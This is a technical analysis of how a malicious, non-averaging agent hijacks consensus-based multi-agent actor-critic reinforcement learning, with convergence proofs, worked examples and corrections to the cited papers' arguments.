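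A malicious agent could prevent convergence by changing its weights. Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that convergence can fail when the weight matrices of different rounds don't share a left eigenvector. If one matrix applies for long enough, the agents approach the minimiser that belongs to its eigenvector. If the matrix then changes to one with a different eigenvector, they move to a different minimiser. The malicious agent could cause this change by averaging honestly for a long stretch and then stopping. As the step sizes shrink, it would need longer and longer stretches to move the team each time. An agent that never averages can't use this method, because the weight matrices then all share the same left eigenvector, even if the links between the other agents change.

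A stubborn agent can instead vary the values it sends. Neither paper works out this attack, but the five-agent team gives a simple example. Let the malicious agent send $+A$ for ten rounds, then $-A$ for ten rounds, and so on, and ignore the local steps. Over ten rounds the gap between the others and the current value shrinks by the factor $q=0.8^{10}\approx0.107$. Once the swing has become regular, the others go from $-M$ to $+M$ during each positive phase. At the start of the phase the gap is $A+M$, and at the end it is $A-M$, so

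$$A-M=q\,(A+M),\qquad M=A\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}\approx0.81A.$$

The cooperative agents agree with one another throughout, but the value they agree on swings between about $-0.81A$ and $+0.81A$ forever. The malicious agent moves the others further when it switches more slowly. Switching every round moves them by only about $0.11A$ in each direction, while switching every 20 rounds moves them by about $0.98A$. Vanishing step sizes don't prevent this, because the cooperative agents' own corrections eventually become too small to dampen the swing.

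### What a constant step size changes

Proposition 4.3 and the 2021 theorem both assume that step sizes go to zero. With the constant step sizes common in practice, the cooperative agents' corrections never fade out, so the malicious agent has only partial control. A simple case that neither paper covers shows how far this control falls short.

Let $N$ fully connected agents with weights $1/N$ estimate one constant reward. The malicious agent has learned its own reward $a$ and keeps sending it. The cooperative agents' private rewards have the mean $R$, and their common estimate is $x$. As in Algorithm 2, each takes a local step before averaging, which on average moves $x$ to $x+\alpha(R-x)$. The estimate stops changing when

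$$x=\frac1N\,a+\frac{N-1}{N}\Big[x+\alpha\,(R-x)\Big],$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x=\frac{a+(N-1)\alpha R}{1+(N-1)\alpha}.$$

The malicious agent's share of the final estimate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\alpha}.$$

In effect, the malicious agent pulls with a strength of 1 and each cooperative agent with a strength of $\alpha$. A small team with a small step size has almost no influence on the result, but enough cooperative agents can together outweigh the malicious one.

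| Agents in the team | Malicious agent's share if it averaged honestly | Share with $\alpha=0.05$ | Share with $\alpha=0.01$ | Share with $\alpha=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 83% | 96% | over 99% |
| 20 | 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 101 | 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

The malicious agent therefore has total control only if the learning steps shrink to zero. Even without total control, determining 17% of the outcome in a team of 101 is about 17 times an equal share. At the learning rate of 0.01 used in Lee and Panagou's simulations, the malicious agent in a fully connected team of 101 would still determine half of the outcome.

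Team size matters here only because each member gets less weight in a larger team. If each cooperative agent gave the malicious agent a weight of 1/5 and split the rest equally among the cooperative agents, the malicious agent's share at $\alpha=0.05$ would be 83% in a team of any size.

Constant step sizes make each cooperative agent slightly stubborn about its own reward. This is similar to the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinions, as described in *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026). Each agent in that model mixes the network's average with its own starting opinion in fixed proportions, and a fully stubborn agent uses only its starting opinion.

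Ying and Sayed (2014), in *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, proved a general result for constant steps and noisy data. They study networks in which some groups send information to others but take none back, and malicious agents are one of their motivating examples. They conclude that the senders fully determine the limits of the receiving agents, regardless of the receivers' own data. This seems to contradict the 17% in the table, but their theorem holds for sufficiently small steps and says only that the agents come close to these limits, with a mean squared error on the order of the largest step size. In the simple case above, the distance between the estimate and the malicious agent's value is

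$$\frac{(N-1)\alpha}{1+(N-1)\alpha}\,|R-a|.$$

It goes to zero with $\alpha$, as the theorem requires, but for a given $\alpha$ it grows with the size of the team. With $R-a=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, it is about 1.7 for five agents and 8.3 for 101, so the theorem's limit describes a large team well only when the steps are very small.

Large teams have less protection where their experience is thin. The calculation assumed that the agents observe the reward in every round, but an agent learns about a particular state and joint action only when they occur. If that happens in a fraction $d$ of rounds, independently of the past, the cooperative agents' pull weakens to $\alpha d$ on average, while averaging goes on in every round. The malicious agent's share of the expected estimate becomes

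$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\alpha d}.$$

With 101 agents, $\alpha=0.05$ and a situation that occurs once in a hundred rounds, the malicious agent's share rises from 17% to 95%. This version applies to a table with a separate entry for each situation. Features common to many situations are corrected more often, which gives the cooperative agents more influence. But any entry or feature that is rarely used will end up close to the malicious agent's value, even in a large team with constant step sizes.

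### More than one stubborn agent

With two stubborn agents that hold different values, the team as a whole can't agree, since neither of the two will move. In a fully connected network with equal weights and vanishing steps, the cooperative agents still agree with one another. If the stubborn agents hold $a$ and $b$, the others settle where

$$x=\frac{a+b}{N}+\frac{N-2}{N}\,x,$$

which gives $x=(a+b)/2$. The two malicious agents partly cancel each other out, but this does nothing for the team's objective. The midpoint depends only on their values, and the cooperative agents' rewards still have no share in it.

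In other networks, the cooperative agents can stay divided permanently, even though they average in every round. For example, five agents might form a line, with stubborn agents at the ends holding 0 and 10. With Metropolis weights, each agent in between settles at the average of its two neighbours, so the three end up at 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

An agent's final value in any such network can be found by following random paths backwards from it. Each path starts at the agent and repeatedly jumps to one of the agents that the current agent averages over, with probabilities equal to the current agent's weights, until it reaches a stubborn agent. The probability of ending at a given stubborn agent is the weight of that agent's value in the starting agent's final value. With only one stubborn agent, every path ends there, so its value alone determines every agent's final value. If a side branch joins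 the line at one point, every path out of the branch passes through that junction, so all the agents on the branch end up with the junction's value.

Malicious agents that work together avoid the cancellation. In Ying and Sayed's analysis, a connected group whose members listen only to each other converges to a compromise among their objectives. If it is the only group of senders, it draws all the receiving agents to that compromise. Two colluding agents can therefore average with each other, which looks more like normal participation, while ignoring everyone else.

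These results assume that all agents average at the same time. The honest algorithm also allows only a random pair to communicate in each round. A single stubborn agent then still draws everyone to its value, but two with different fixed values do more harm than under simultaneous averaging, because they can keep the other agents' values from converging. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) proves that any agent influenced by both never settles. In its simplest example, one ordinary agent meets two stubborn agents at random, one holding 0 and the other 1, and moves halfway towards the value of whichever it has just met. A long enough run of meetings with the same agent brings it arbitrarily close to that agent's value. Such runs keep occurring, so its value keeps moving across the whole range, although its average over time settles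 at 1/2. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) likewise reports that simultaneous averaging typically splits the agents into clusters, whereas random meetings keep their values fluctuating.

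## Convergence of the value and reward estimates under attack

With learning switched off, one stubborn agent draws everyone to its own value. Theorem 1 of Figura and colleagues is the corresponding result with learning switched on. It holds the joint policy fixed and follows the two sets of parameters that the agents exchange, the reward model's $\lambda$ and the critic's $v$. If agent $j$ is malicious, the estimates of all agents converge with probability one to the same limits $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$, which are the unique solutions of

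$$F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}\left(R^j-F\lambda_\theta\right)=0,\qquad \Phi^\top D_\theta^{s}\left(R^j_\theta+\gamma P_\theta\Phi v_\theta-\Phi v_\theta\right)=0.$$

$R^j$ lists the malicious agent's expected reward for every state and joint action, and $R^j_\theta$ lists its expected reward in each state under the current policies. The equations are the same as the honest team's, except that $R^j$ and $R^j_\theta$ replace the team averages $\bar R$ and $\bar R_\theta$.

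The joint action from the earlier example gives agent 1 a reward of 4 and agent 2 a reward of −6. Suppose it is the only action in the only state. In an honest team, both reward models converge to −1 and, with $\gamma=0.9$, both critics converge to $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$. If agent 1 is malicious, the reward models converge to 4 and the critics to 40. Agent 2 still receives −6 in every round and still corrects its estimates towards that reward, but ends up estimating that the team earns 4 per step.

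The equations no longer contain the cooperative agents' rewards, the size of the team or the averaging weights. They still depend on the cooperative agents' policies, because $D_\theta^{s}$, $D_\theta^{s,a}$ and $P_\theta$ depend on how every agent acts. The limits are therefore a sound estimate of the wrong quantity, namely how well agent $j$ does when the whole team follows its current policies.

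### What the theorem assumes

Most of the assumptions carry over from the honest algorithm. Every policy gives every action a positive probability and varies smoothly with its parameters. Every state can be reached from every other, and the states don't repeat in a fixed cycle. In the long run, the team therefore spends a fixed, positive fraction of its time in each state, and these fractions form the stationary distribution. All rewards are bounded. The critic's step sizes meet the earlier conditions, and the ratio of each step size to the one before it tends to 1.

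The reward model and the critic must be linear in their parameters, with bounded features, none of which is a linear combination of the others. This last requirement makes the limits unique. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2024) shows that with redundant features, many parameter vectors solve the critic's equation, but they all give the same values. Zhang and colleagues also required that no linear combination of the critic's features be constant across states, because without discounting, adding the same constant to every value leaves the equation satisfied. The 2021 theorem doesn't need this condition because with discounting, adding a constant breaks the equation.

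The conditions on the consensus matrix are those of the honest algorithm without the balanced columns, and $\eta$ is the fixed minimum for positive weights. Condition 4.3 in the paper makes precise that averaging shrinks disagreement: the spectral norm of

$$\mathbb E\left[C_t^\top\left(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)C_t\right]$$

must be below 1. For a matrix of this kind, the spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

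Finally, the theorem assumes exactly one malicious agent with a well-defined objective. It does not cover an agent that keeps changing its invented reward, because that agent's own estimates might never converge.

### From a noisy update to a differential equation

Write $z_t^i$ for the list that contains both $\lambda_t^i$ and $v_t^i$, and stack the lists of all agents into one long list $z_t$. A full round of learning and averaging is then

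$$z_{t+1}=(C_t\otimes I)\left[z_t+\alpha_{v,t}\left(A_tz_t+b_t\right)\right].$$

The square bracket is the local step. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the same averaging weights apply to every entry of the agents' lists. $A_t$ contains one copy per agent of the matrix

$$A_t'=\begin{pmatrix}-f_tf_t^\top&0\\0&\varphi_t\left(\gamma\varphi_{t+1}-\varphi_t\right)^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

where $f_t$ and $\varphi_t$ are the current features of the reward model and the critic. All agents have the same $A_t'$, because they observe the same states and actions and use the same features. Their private rewards enter only through $b_t$, in which agent $i$'s part $b_t^i$ is its reward $r_{t+1}^i$ multiplied by these features.

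Agent $j$'s row of $C_t$ has a single 1, so its part of the update separates from the rest:

$$z_{t+1}^j=z_t^j+\alpha_{v,t}\left(A_t'z_t^j+b_t^j\right).$$

Each such step is noisy, because it depends on the state and action that happened to occur. But when the step sizes are small, $z^j$ hardly moves over a long run of rounds, and the team visits states and actions in roughly their long-run proportions during that run. The total movement is then close to what the average step would have produced. Replacing $A_t'$ and $b_t^j$ by their long-run averages and letting the steps become infinitely small gives an ordinary differential equation, which describes smooth movement without noise:

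$$\dot\lambda=F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}\left(R^j-F\lambda\right),\qquad \dot v=\Phi^\top D_\theta^{s}\left(R^j_\theta+\gamma P_\theta\Phi v-\Phi v\right).$$

The dot stands for the rate of change. The estimates stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives the two equations of Theorem 1.

Round $t$ advances time in the differential equation by $\alpha_{v,t}$. With $\alpha_{v,t}=t^{-0.6}$, the first 100 rounds cover about 14 units of time and the first 100,000 cover about 248. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, this time grows without bound, which gives the solution time to converge to its equilibrium. In the simplest case, a reward model with one parameter $x$ learns a constant mean reward $R$, and the equation is $\dot x=R-x$. The initial error shrinks by the factor $e^{-\tau}$ after $\tau$ units of time, so less than a millionth of it is left after 14 units.

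Zhang and colleagues take the convergence result from a textbook by Borkar. If the noisy estimates stay bounded and all solutions of the differential equation approach the same equilibrium, wherever they start, then the estimates converge to that equilibrium with probability one.

### The three lemmas

Lemma 1 states that all agents' estimates stay bounded. When the estimates are very large, the rewards are negligible in comparison, so the average local step is almost a fixed matrix multiplied by the estimates. If every solution of the differential equation with that matrix and no rewards converges to zero, the updates pull large estimates back, which keeps them bounded.

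By Lemma 2, the malicious agent's own estimates converge to $z_\theta$, which consists of $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$. This agent never averages its estimates with other agents', so it updates as a single agent learning from $r^j$ would, and the result for single learners applies directly.

Lemma 3 states that the disagreement $z_t^i-\langle z_t\rangle$ goes to zero for every agent $i$, where $\langle z_t\rangle$ is the mean of all agents' lists, including the malicious agent's.

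Neither of the last two lemmas identifies the cooperative agents' limit alone, but together they do, because

$$z_t^i-z_\theta=\left(z_t^i-\langle z_t\rangle\right)-\left(z_t^j-\langle z_t\rangle\right)+\left(z_t^j-z_\theta\right).$$

The first two brackets vanish by Lemma 3 and the third by Lemma 2. The second half of the proof is harder when no agent is malicious, because Zhang and colleagues had to show that the mean of all the agents' estimates behaves like a single learner that sees the team-average reward. Under attack, this step is unnecessary because the single learner is the malicious agent itself.

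### Why the malicious agent's estimates settle

Lemmas 1 and 2 both require the differential equation to be stable. For the reward model, it is stable because its matrix, $-F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}F$, is negative definite. For any non-zero vector $u$, the product $-u^\top F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}Fu$ is negative because it is minus a weighted sum of squares.

The critic's matrix is $\Phi^\top D_\theta^s(\gamma P_\theta-I)\Phi$. To show that its eigenvalues have negative real parts, Figura and colleagues write that the transition matrix $P_\theta$ "has positive eigenvalues that are less than or equal to 1". This is not true of all transition matrices. Suppose that there are two states, and that in each of them the team moves to the other state with probability 0.9:

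$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This chain meets the theorem's assumptions, but its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. With three or more states, eigenvalues can also be complex.

Positive eigenvalues wouldn't be enough anyway. Take

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1 and 0.05, and give the critic a single feature that equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The critic's matrix is then a single number. If the two states have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the diagonal of $D$, and $\gamma=0.9$, it is

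$$w_1\cdot1\cdot(0.9\cdot1.9-1)+w_2\cdot2\cdot(0.9\cdot1.95-2)=0.71\,w_1-0.49\,w_2.$$

With equal weights this is +0.11, so the estimate would grow without limit. But a team that follows its policy spends 1/19 of its time in the first state and 18/19 in the second. With those weights the number is about −0.43, and the estimate settles. Stability depends on the weights being the stationary distribution, and the argument from the eigenvalues of $P_\theta$ omits this condition. Zhang and colleagues leave the same gap when they go from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix to those of the whole product.

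The standard argument avoids eigenvalues of $P_\theta$ altogether. It measures a list $x$ of values, one per state, by the norm $\|x\|_D^2=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,x(s)^2$, where $d_\theta$ is the stationary distribution. *On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (2023) traces the use of this norm back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1996. The first step is to show that $P_\theta$ can't make $x$ larger in this norm, for which *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) gives a short proof. With a finite number of states it reads

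$$\|P_\theta x\|_D^2=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\Big(\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s)\,x(s')\Big)^2\le\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s)\,x(s')^2=\|x\|_D^2.$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The last equality holds because $d_\theta$ is stationary, so if the state has distribution $d_\theta$ now, it has the same distribution one step later.

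Now write $x=\Phi u$ for any non-zero parameter list $u$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$x^\top D_\theta^s(\gamma P_\theta-I)\,x\le\gamma\,\|x\|_D\,\|P_\theta x\|_D-\|x\|_D^2\le-(1-\gamma)\,\|x\|_D^2.$$

*Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) proves the same bound. Its right-hand side is negative because independent features make $x$ non-zero and every state has positive weight. In the two-state example, the bound is about −0.38 and the actual value is −0.43, which satisfies it. A lemma in *On the Stability of Random Matrix Product with Markovian Noise* (2021) confirms that a matrix with a negative quadratic form has only eigenvalues with negative real parts. The differential equation is therefore stable, so the paper's conclusion is right, although the reason it gives is wrong.

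The correct argument also shows that the attack needs no special tuning. The malicious agent learns from the states the team visits, so its critic is stable for any bounded reward function it chooses. This guarantee would not hold if the attacker trained its critic on a selection of past experience.

### Whether the others follow

For Lemma 3, Figura and colleagues rely on the honest proof, which uses condition 4.3. Write $\rho$ for the spectral norm in that condition, $z_{\perp,t}$ for the stacked list of all agents' deviations from the mean, and $y_{t+1}=A_tz_t+b_t$ for the local corrections. The proof starts from

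$$\mathbb E\left\|z_{\perp,t+1}\right\|^2\le\rho\;\mathbb E\left\|z_{\perp,t}+\alpha_{v,t}\,y_{t+1}\right\|^2.$$

If $\rho<1$, averaging removes a fixed fraction of the squared disagreement in each round, while bounded local corrections add less and less disagreement. The expected squared disagreement then falls at least as fast as $\alpha_{v,t}^2$, up to a constant factor. The squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the disagreement goes to zero.

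Figura and colleagues remark that the condition holds when the communication graph is connected on average. Zhang and colleagues had reported only that the condition is equivalent to connectivity for gossip-type communication, and their matrices had balanced columns. A malicious agent unbalances the columns, so the condition needs to be checked again. Neither paper does this, so the arithmetic below is this report's own.

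For a fixed matrix $C$ and a list $x$ of one number per agent,

$$x^\top C^\top\left(I-\tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)Cx=\sum_i(Cx)_i^2-\frac1N\Big(\sum_i(Cx)_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the sum of squared deviations from the mean after one round of averaging. The spectral norm is its largest possible value when the squares of the starting numbers add up to 1.

In the paper's simulation of five fully connected agents, the malicious agent still holds $x_1$ after one round, and each of the other four holds the mean $m$ of all five original numbers. With $d=x_1-m$, the squared deviations from the new team average add up to $(0.8d)^2+4\,(0.2d)^2=0.8\,d^2$. Since $d=0.8x_1-0.2(x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5)$, the largest possible $d^2$ is $0.8^2+4\cdot0.2^2=0.8$ when the squares of the original numbers sum to 1. The spectral norm is therefore $0.8\cdot0.8=0.64$, and the condition holds for this team.

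It can fail in other connected teams. Suppose that there are ten agents, that five of the nine cooperative ones give the malicious agent a weight of 1/2, and that the other four don't hear it directly. Let the malicious agent hold 1 and everyone else 0. After one round, the malicious agent holds 1, five agents hold 1/2 and four hold 0. The squares add up to $1+5\cdot\tfrac14=2.25$ and the numbers to 3.5, so the result is

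$$2.25-\frac{3.5^2}{10}=1.025.$$

The squares of the starting values add up to 1, so the spectral norm is at least 1.025 and condition 4.3 fails. Simple averaging produces these weights if five agents each average equally over themselves and the malicious agent, and the other four each average equally over themselves and one of those five. So connectivity alone does not guarantee the condition, and the paper's remark is too strong.

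The agents in this example still come to agree. Without local steps, the sum of squared deviations starts at 0.9, rises to 1.025, then falls to about 0.76 and 0.39, and after 20 rounds every agent is within 0.00003 of the malicious agent's value. The disagreement grows at first only because the five agents move towards the malicious agent one round before the other four do. Lin, Gupta and Liu (2021) explain in *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation* that once columns can be unbalanced, there may be no quadratic measure of disagreement that shrinks in every round. They prove agreement in another way, with a limit that gives each agent's reward some weight. If all the weight were on agent $j$, their limit would match Theorem 1. However, they assume that over time information can flow from every agent to every other, and a stubborn agent takes in none.

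A team with a stubborn agent has a rooted graph, meaning one with paths from a single agent, the root (here agent $j$), to all the others. A lemma by Sundaram and Gharesifard proves agreement on rooted graphs without requiring balanced columns or a condition on the spectral norm. The lemma assumes bounded corrections, but the corrections in Algorithm 2 grow with the estimates, so applying it here requires Lemma 1 first.

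Lemma 1 has a weak point in its proof of boundedness. Figura and colleagues borrow a proof that tracks the mean of all agents' estimates and assumes that the columns of the consensus matrix sum to one on average. They replace the averaged differential equation with the one for an agent that skips the consensus step, but this covers only the malicious agent.

Measuring everyone's distance from agent $j$, instead of from the mean, closes both gaps. Let $e_t^i=z_t^i-z_t^j$. Subtracting agent $j$'s update from agent $i$'s gives

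$$e_{t+1}^i=\sum_{k\ne j}c_t(i,k)\left[\left(I+\alpha_{v,t}A_t'\right)e_t^k+\alpha_{v,t}\left(b_t^k-b_t^j\right)\right].$$

The sum leaves out agent $j$, whose distance from itself is zero. For an agent that hears $j$ directly, the remaining weights add up to at most $1-\eta$, so averaging shrinks its distance. Agents further away benefit a few rounds later. In a fixed network with paths from $j$ to everyone, no path needs more than $N-1$ links, so $N-1$ rounds of averaging multiply the largest distance $G_t$ by at most $1-\eta^{N-1}$. Features and rewards are bounded, so for some constant $K$ the local steps change this by a limited amount:

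$$G_{t+N-1}\le\left(1-\eta^{N-1}\right)G_t+K\alpha_{v,t}\left(1+G_t\right).$$

The factor in front of $G_t$ stays below 1 and $\alpha_{v,t}$ goes to zero, so $G_t$ also goes to zero. The malicious agent's estimates converge by Lemma 2, so the cooperative agents' estimates converge to the same limits and are therefore bounded.

Theorem 1 therefore holds in every fixed network with a path from the malicious agent to each of the others, even when condition 4.3 fails, so the attack also works in some networks that the paper's assumptions don't cover.

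The remaining distance shrinks with the step size, as in the earlier example of a constant reward. For five agents, a reward difference of 10 and $\alpha_{v,t}=t^{-0.6}$, the distance averages about 2 after 100 rounds and about 0.04 after 100,000.

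## Why the cooperative agents' policies come to serve the malicious agent

Theorem 1 assumes fixed policies, but the algorithm updates them every round. The agents never send or average their policy parameters, so the malicious agent can't alter another agent's $\theta$ directly. It influences the other agents' learning only through the error $\Delta$ that each actor computes from $\lambda$ and $v$.

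### How corrupted estimates steer the actors

Cooperative agent $i$ changes its policy by a small multiple of $\Delta_t^i\,\psi_t^i$, so the sign of the error $\Delta_t^i$ determines whether the action just taken becomes more or less likely. The agent computes this error from the reward model's output and the critic's values for the current and next states. Its private reward does not appear in the error.

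Suppose that $\lambda$ and $v$ have converged under attack and fit the malicious agent's reward exactly. For a given state and joint action, the average of $\Delta$ over the possible next states is then

$$r^j(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V^j(s')\mid s,a\right]-V^j(s)=A^j(s,a),$$

which is the malicious agent's own advantage. On average, agent $i$ therefore moves along $\mathbb E[A^j\psi^i]$. The policy gradient theorem works for any reward function, so, apart from a discrepancy over discounting, this is the direction in which changing $\theta^i$ raises agent $j$'s return. The cooperative agent has carried out a correct policy step for the wrong reward.

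Cooperative agents learn from the reward model's estimates instead of the rewards they receive themselves. In an honest team, this keeps an agent from pursuing its private interest at the team's expense. Under attack, it means that an agent will learn to repeat an action that always reduces its own reward if the corrupted estimates rate that action above average.

### Theorem 2 and the slower timescale

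Figura and colleagues state the result for the policies as Theorem 2, which they take over from Zhang and colleagues. With probability one, every agent's policy parameters converge to an asymptotically stable equilibrium of

$$\dot\theta^i=\hat\Gamma^i\left[\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left(\Delta_\theta\,\psi_\theta^i\right)\right],\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the error computed with the limits $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ from Theorem 1. An equilibrium is a point where the policies stop moving, and it is asymptotically stable if they return to it after a small disturbance. The operator $\hat\Gamma^i$ keeps the parameters within fixed bounds by removing any part of a step that points outwards at the edge. Zhang and colleagues use the bounds for the proof and note that an implementation may not need them.

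The honest team's equation has the same form, but its $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ describe the team-average reward. Since the equation applies to all $N$ agents, including the malicious one, the attacked team learns like an honest team in which every member receives $r^j$.

The equation treats the estimates as if they had already converged for the current policies, which is reasonable because the actors' step sizes shrink faster than the critics'. With $\alpha_{v,t}=t^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_{\theta,t}=t^{-1}$, the actors cover about 2.3 units of time in their differential equation between rounds 100 and 1,000, while the estimates cover about 24 in theirs. Between rounds 100,000 and 1,000,000, the actors again cover about 2.3 units, but the estimates cover about 378.

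Lee and Panagou set out this step in the proof for their own algorithm. The limits $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ change continuously with the policies, so a small policy step moves them only slightly. The gap between the current estimates and the limits for the current policies therefore goes to zero, and so does the resulting error in $\Delta$. Their estimates are of the team's reward, but this part of the argument also holds for the malicious agent's reward. So as the team's behaviour changes, the cooperative agents keep receiving up-to-date estimates of how well it serves agent $j$.

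The malicious agent's policy must also change slowly. It does in the 2021 attack, because agent $j$ runs the same actor update as the other agents. If agent $j$ kept switching abruptly between policies, the states the team visits could change faster than the estimates could adjust, and Theorem 2 would not apply.

### A team that learns to idle

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 each choose between working ($a=1$) and idling ($a=0$), and that there is only one state. Each receives a reward of $2a$, so working earns more than idling. Agent 3 is malicious and has no choice to make, and its reward is $-(a^1+a^2)$.

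If all three agents average honestly, the reward models converge to the team average,

$$\frac{2a^1+2a^2-(a^1+a^2)}{3}=\frac{a^1+a^2}{3}.$$

If agent 3 stops averaging, they converge to $-(a^1+a^2)$. Agent 3's reward is the same in both cases.

Let agents 1 and 2 have logistic policies, so that each works with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $\psi=a-p$. With a single state, $\Delta$ is the estimated reward minus its average under the current policies. At even odds, the four equally likely outcomes give agent 1 these values:

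| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $\psi$ for agent 1 | $\Delta$ if agent 3 averages | $\Delta$ if agent 3 never averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | +1/2 | +1/3 | −1 |
| works | idles | +1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| idles | works | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| idles | idles | −1/2 | −1/3 | +1 |

The average of $\Delta\psi$ is $+1/12$ with honest averaging and $-1/4$ under attack. The same holds for agent 2, so both agents learn to work with honest averaging and to idle under attack. When both work under attack, each receives a reward of 2 but still becomes less likely to work. The three agents' rewards approach 2, 2 and −2 in an honest team, and all approach 0 in the attacked team. The attack therefore raises agent 3's reward by about 2 per round and lowers each of the others' by about 2.

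Agent 3 can make the other agents idle without exaggerating its loss. Suppose its reward is $c\,(a^1+a^2)$. With honest averaging, each worker's contribution to the estimate is $(2+c)/3$, so the team learns to idle only if $c<-2$, when work reduces agent 3's reward by more than it raises the worker's. If agent 3 never averages, the contribution is $c$, and any negative number is enough. A loss of 0.01 per worker would eventually make both agents idle, although they would learn more slowly. Raising the workers' reward from 2 to 2,000 would make no difference. The November follow-up, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021), accordingly describes the resulting policies as possibly "arbitrarily poor for the team objective".

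Constant step sizes give the malicious agent only partial control over the estimates, but this can still reverse what the agents learn. The cooperative agents' mean reward is $a^1+a^2$, the exact opposite of agent 3's reward. If agent 3 determines a share $w$ of the estimate, the result is

$$w\left[-(a^1+a^2)\right]+(1-w)(a^1+a^2)=(1-2w)(a^1+a^2).$$

Both agents therefore learn to idle whenever $w$ exceeds one half.

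How long this takes depends heavily on the actors' step sizes. Suppose the estimates have already converged to agent 3's reward and the actors follow their average updates. With a constant actor step of 0.001, as in Lee and Panagou's simulations, the probability of working falls from 50% to 10% in about 13,300 rounds. An honest team would need nearly 40,000 rounds to raise it from 50% to 90%, because averaging dilutes the reward for work. With $\alpha_{\theta,t}=1/t$, which meets the theorem's conditions, an attack that begins at round 100 would reach 10% only at about round 59 million. Theorem 2 guarantees where the policies end up, but not that they get there within a realistic training run.

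### What "maximise" means

Figura and colleagues conclude that the final policy "locally maximizes the adversary's objective function". More precisely, the team approaches a policy that small changes no longer improve, according to the estimates of agent $j$'s reward and value in the states the team visits. This may not be the best policy for agent $j$.

The paper also remarks that the policies converge to an equilibrium where the estimated error $\Delta$ is zero. This is not what the limiting equation requires. Leaving aside the bounds on the parameters, an equilibrium requires the expected product to be zero,

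$$\mathbb E\left[\Delta_\theta\,\psi_\theta^i\right]=0\quad\text{for every agent }i.$$

Individual errors can still be positive or negative. The average error doesn't indicate whether the agents have finished learning either, because with exact estimates it is zero under every policy. In the table, both columns of errors average to zero at even odds, although the agents are still learning.

The work-or-idle example also shows that the policies need bounds to stop changing. Under attack, the expected product is $-p(1-p)$, which is negative for every finite $\theta$, so the policies keep moving until they hit a bound. If the bound is $\theta=-5$, each agent still works about 0.7% of the time. When agent 1 works alone, the error is about −0.99, even though the policies have reached their final values.

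#### Local optima

An equilibrium can be much worse for the malicious agent than the best available policy. Suppose that agent 3 now receives 3 if both others work, 2 if both idle and 0 if they choose differently. If agent 2 works with probability $p^2$ (the 2 is a label, not an exponent), making agent 1 more likely to work changes agent 3's expected reward at the rate

$$3p^2-2(1-p^2)=5p^2-2.$$

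If both agents start by working 30% of the time, this rate is −0.5, so both learn to idle. Agent 3 ends up with about 2 when it could have had 3. An honest team with this shared reward would also learn to idle. But agent 3 can invent a reward of 3 for joint work and 0 for everything else. Working then always looks better to both agents, so they learn to work together. An attacker that understands the problem may therefore do better by broadcasting an invented reward than its real one.

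#### Approximation errors

The estimates may also fit the malicious agent's reward badly. With $h_j^i(\theta)=\mathbb E[A^j\psi^i]$ for the direction that exact estimates would give, the actual direction is

$$\mathbb E\left[\Delta_\theta\psi^i\right]=h_j^i(\theta)+\mathbb E\left[\left(f_t^\top\lambda_\theta-r^j\right)\psi^i\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[\left(\varphi_{t+1}^\top v_\theta-V^j(s_{t+1})\right)\psi^i\right].$$

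Zhang and colleagues give a similar formula for the honest team, but with the critic's error at the current state. That error has no effect on average, because $\psi^i$ averages to zero over agent $i$'s actions in any state. The critic's errors matter at the states the actions lead to.

Figura and colleagues suggest choosing better models of the reward and the value to bring the final policy closer to the optimum. This helps an honest team, but during an attack it lets the cooperative agents learn the malicious agent's objective more accurately, so their policies serve that agent better.

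#### Discounting

As in an honest team, the actors don't give early states the extra weight that the exact gradient of a discounted objective would. Differentiating the value function and averaging over the stationary distribution $d_\theta$ shows what their direction does instead:

$$h_j^i(\theta)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}V_\theta^j(s).$$

It raises agent $j$'s discounted value in the states where the team spends its time, but it doesn't account for how a policy change alters the time the team spends in each state.

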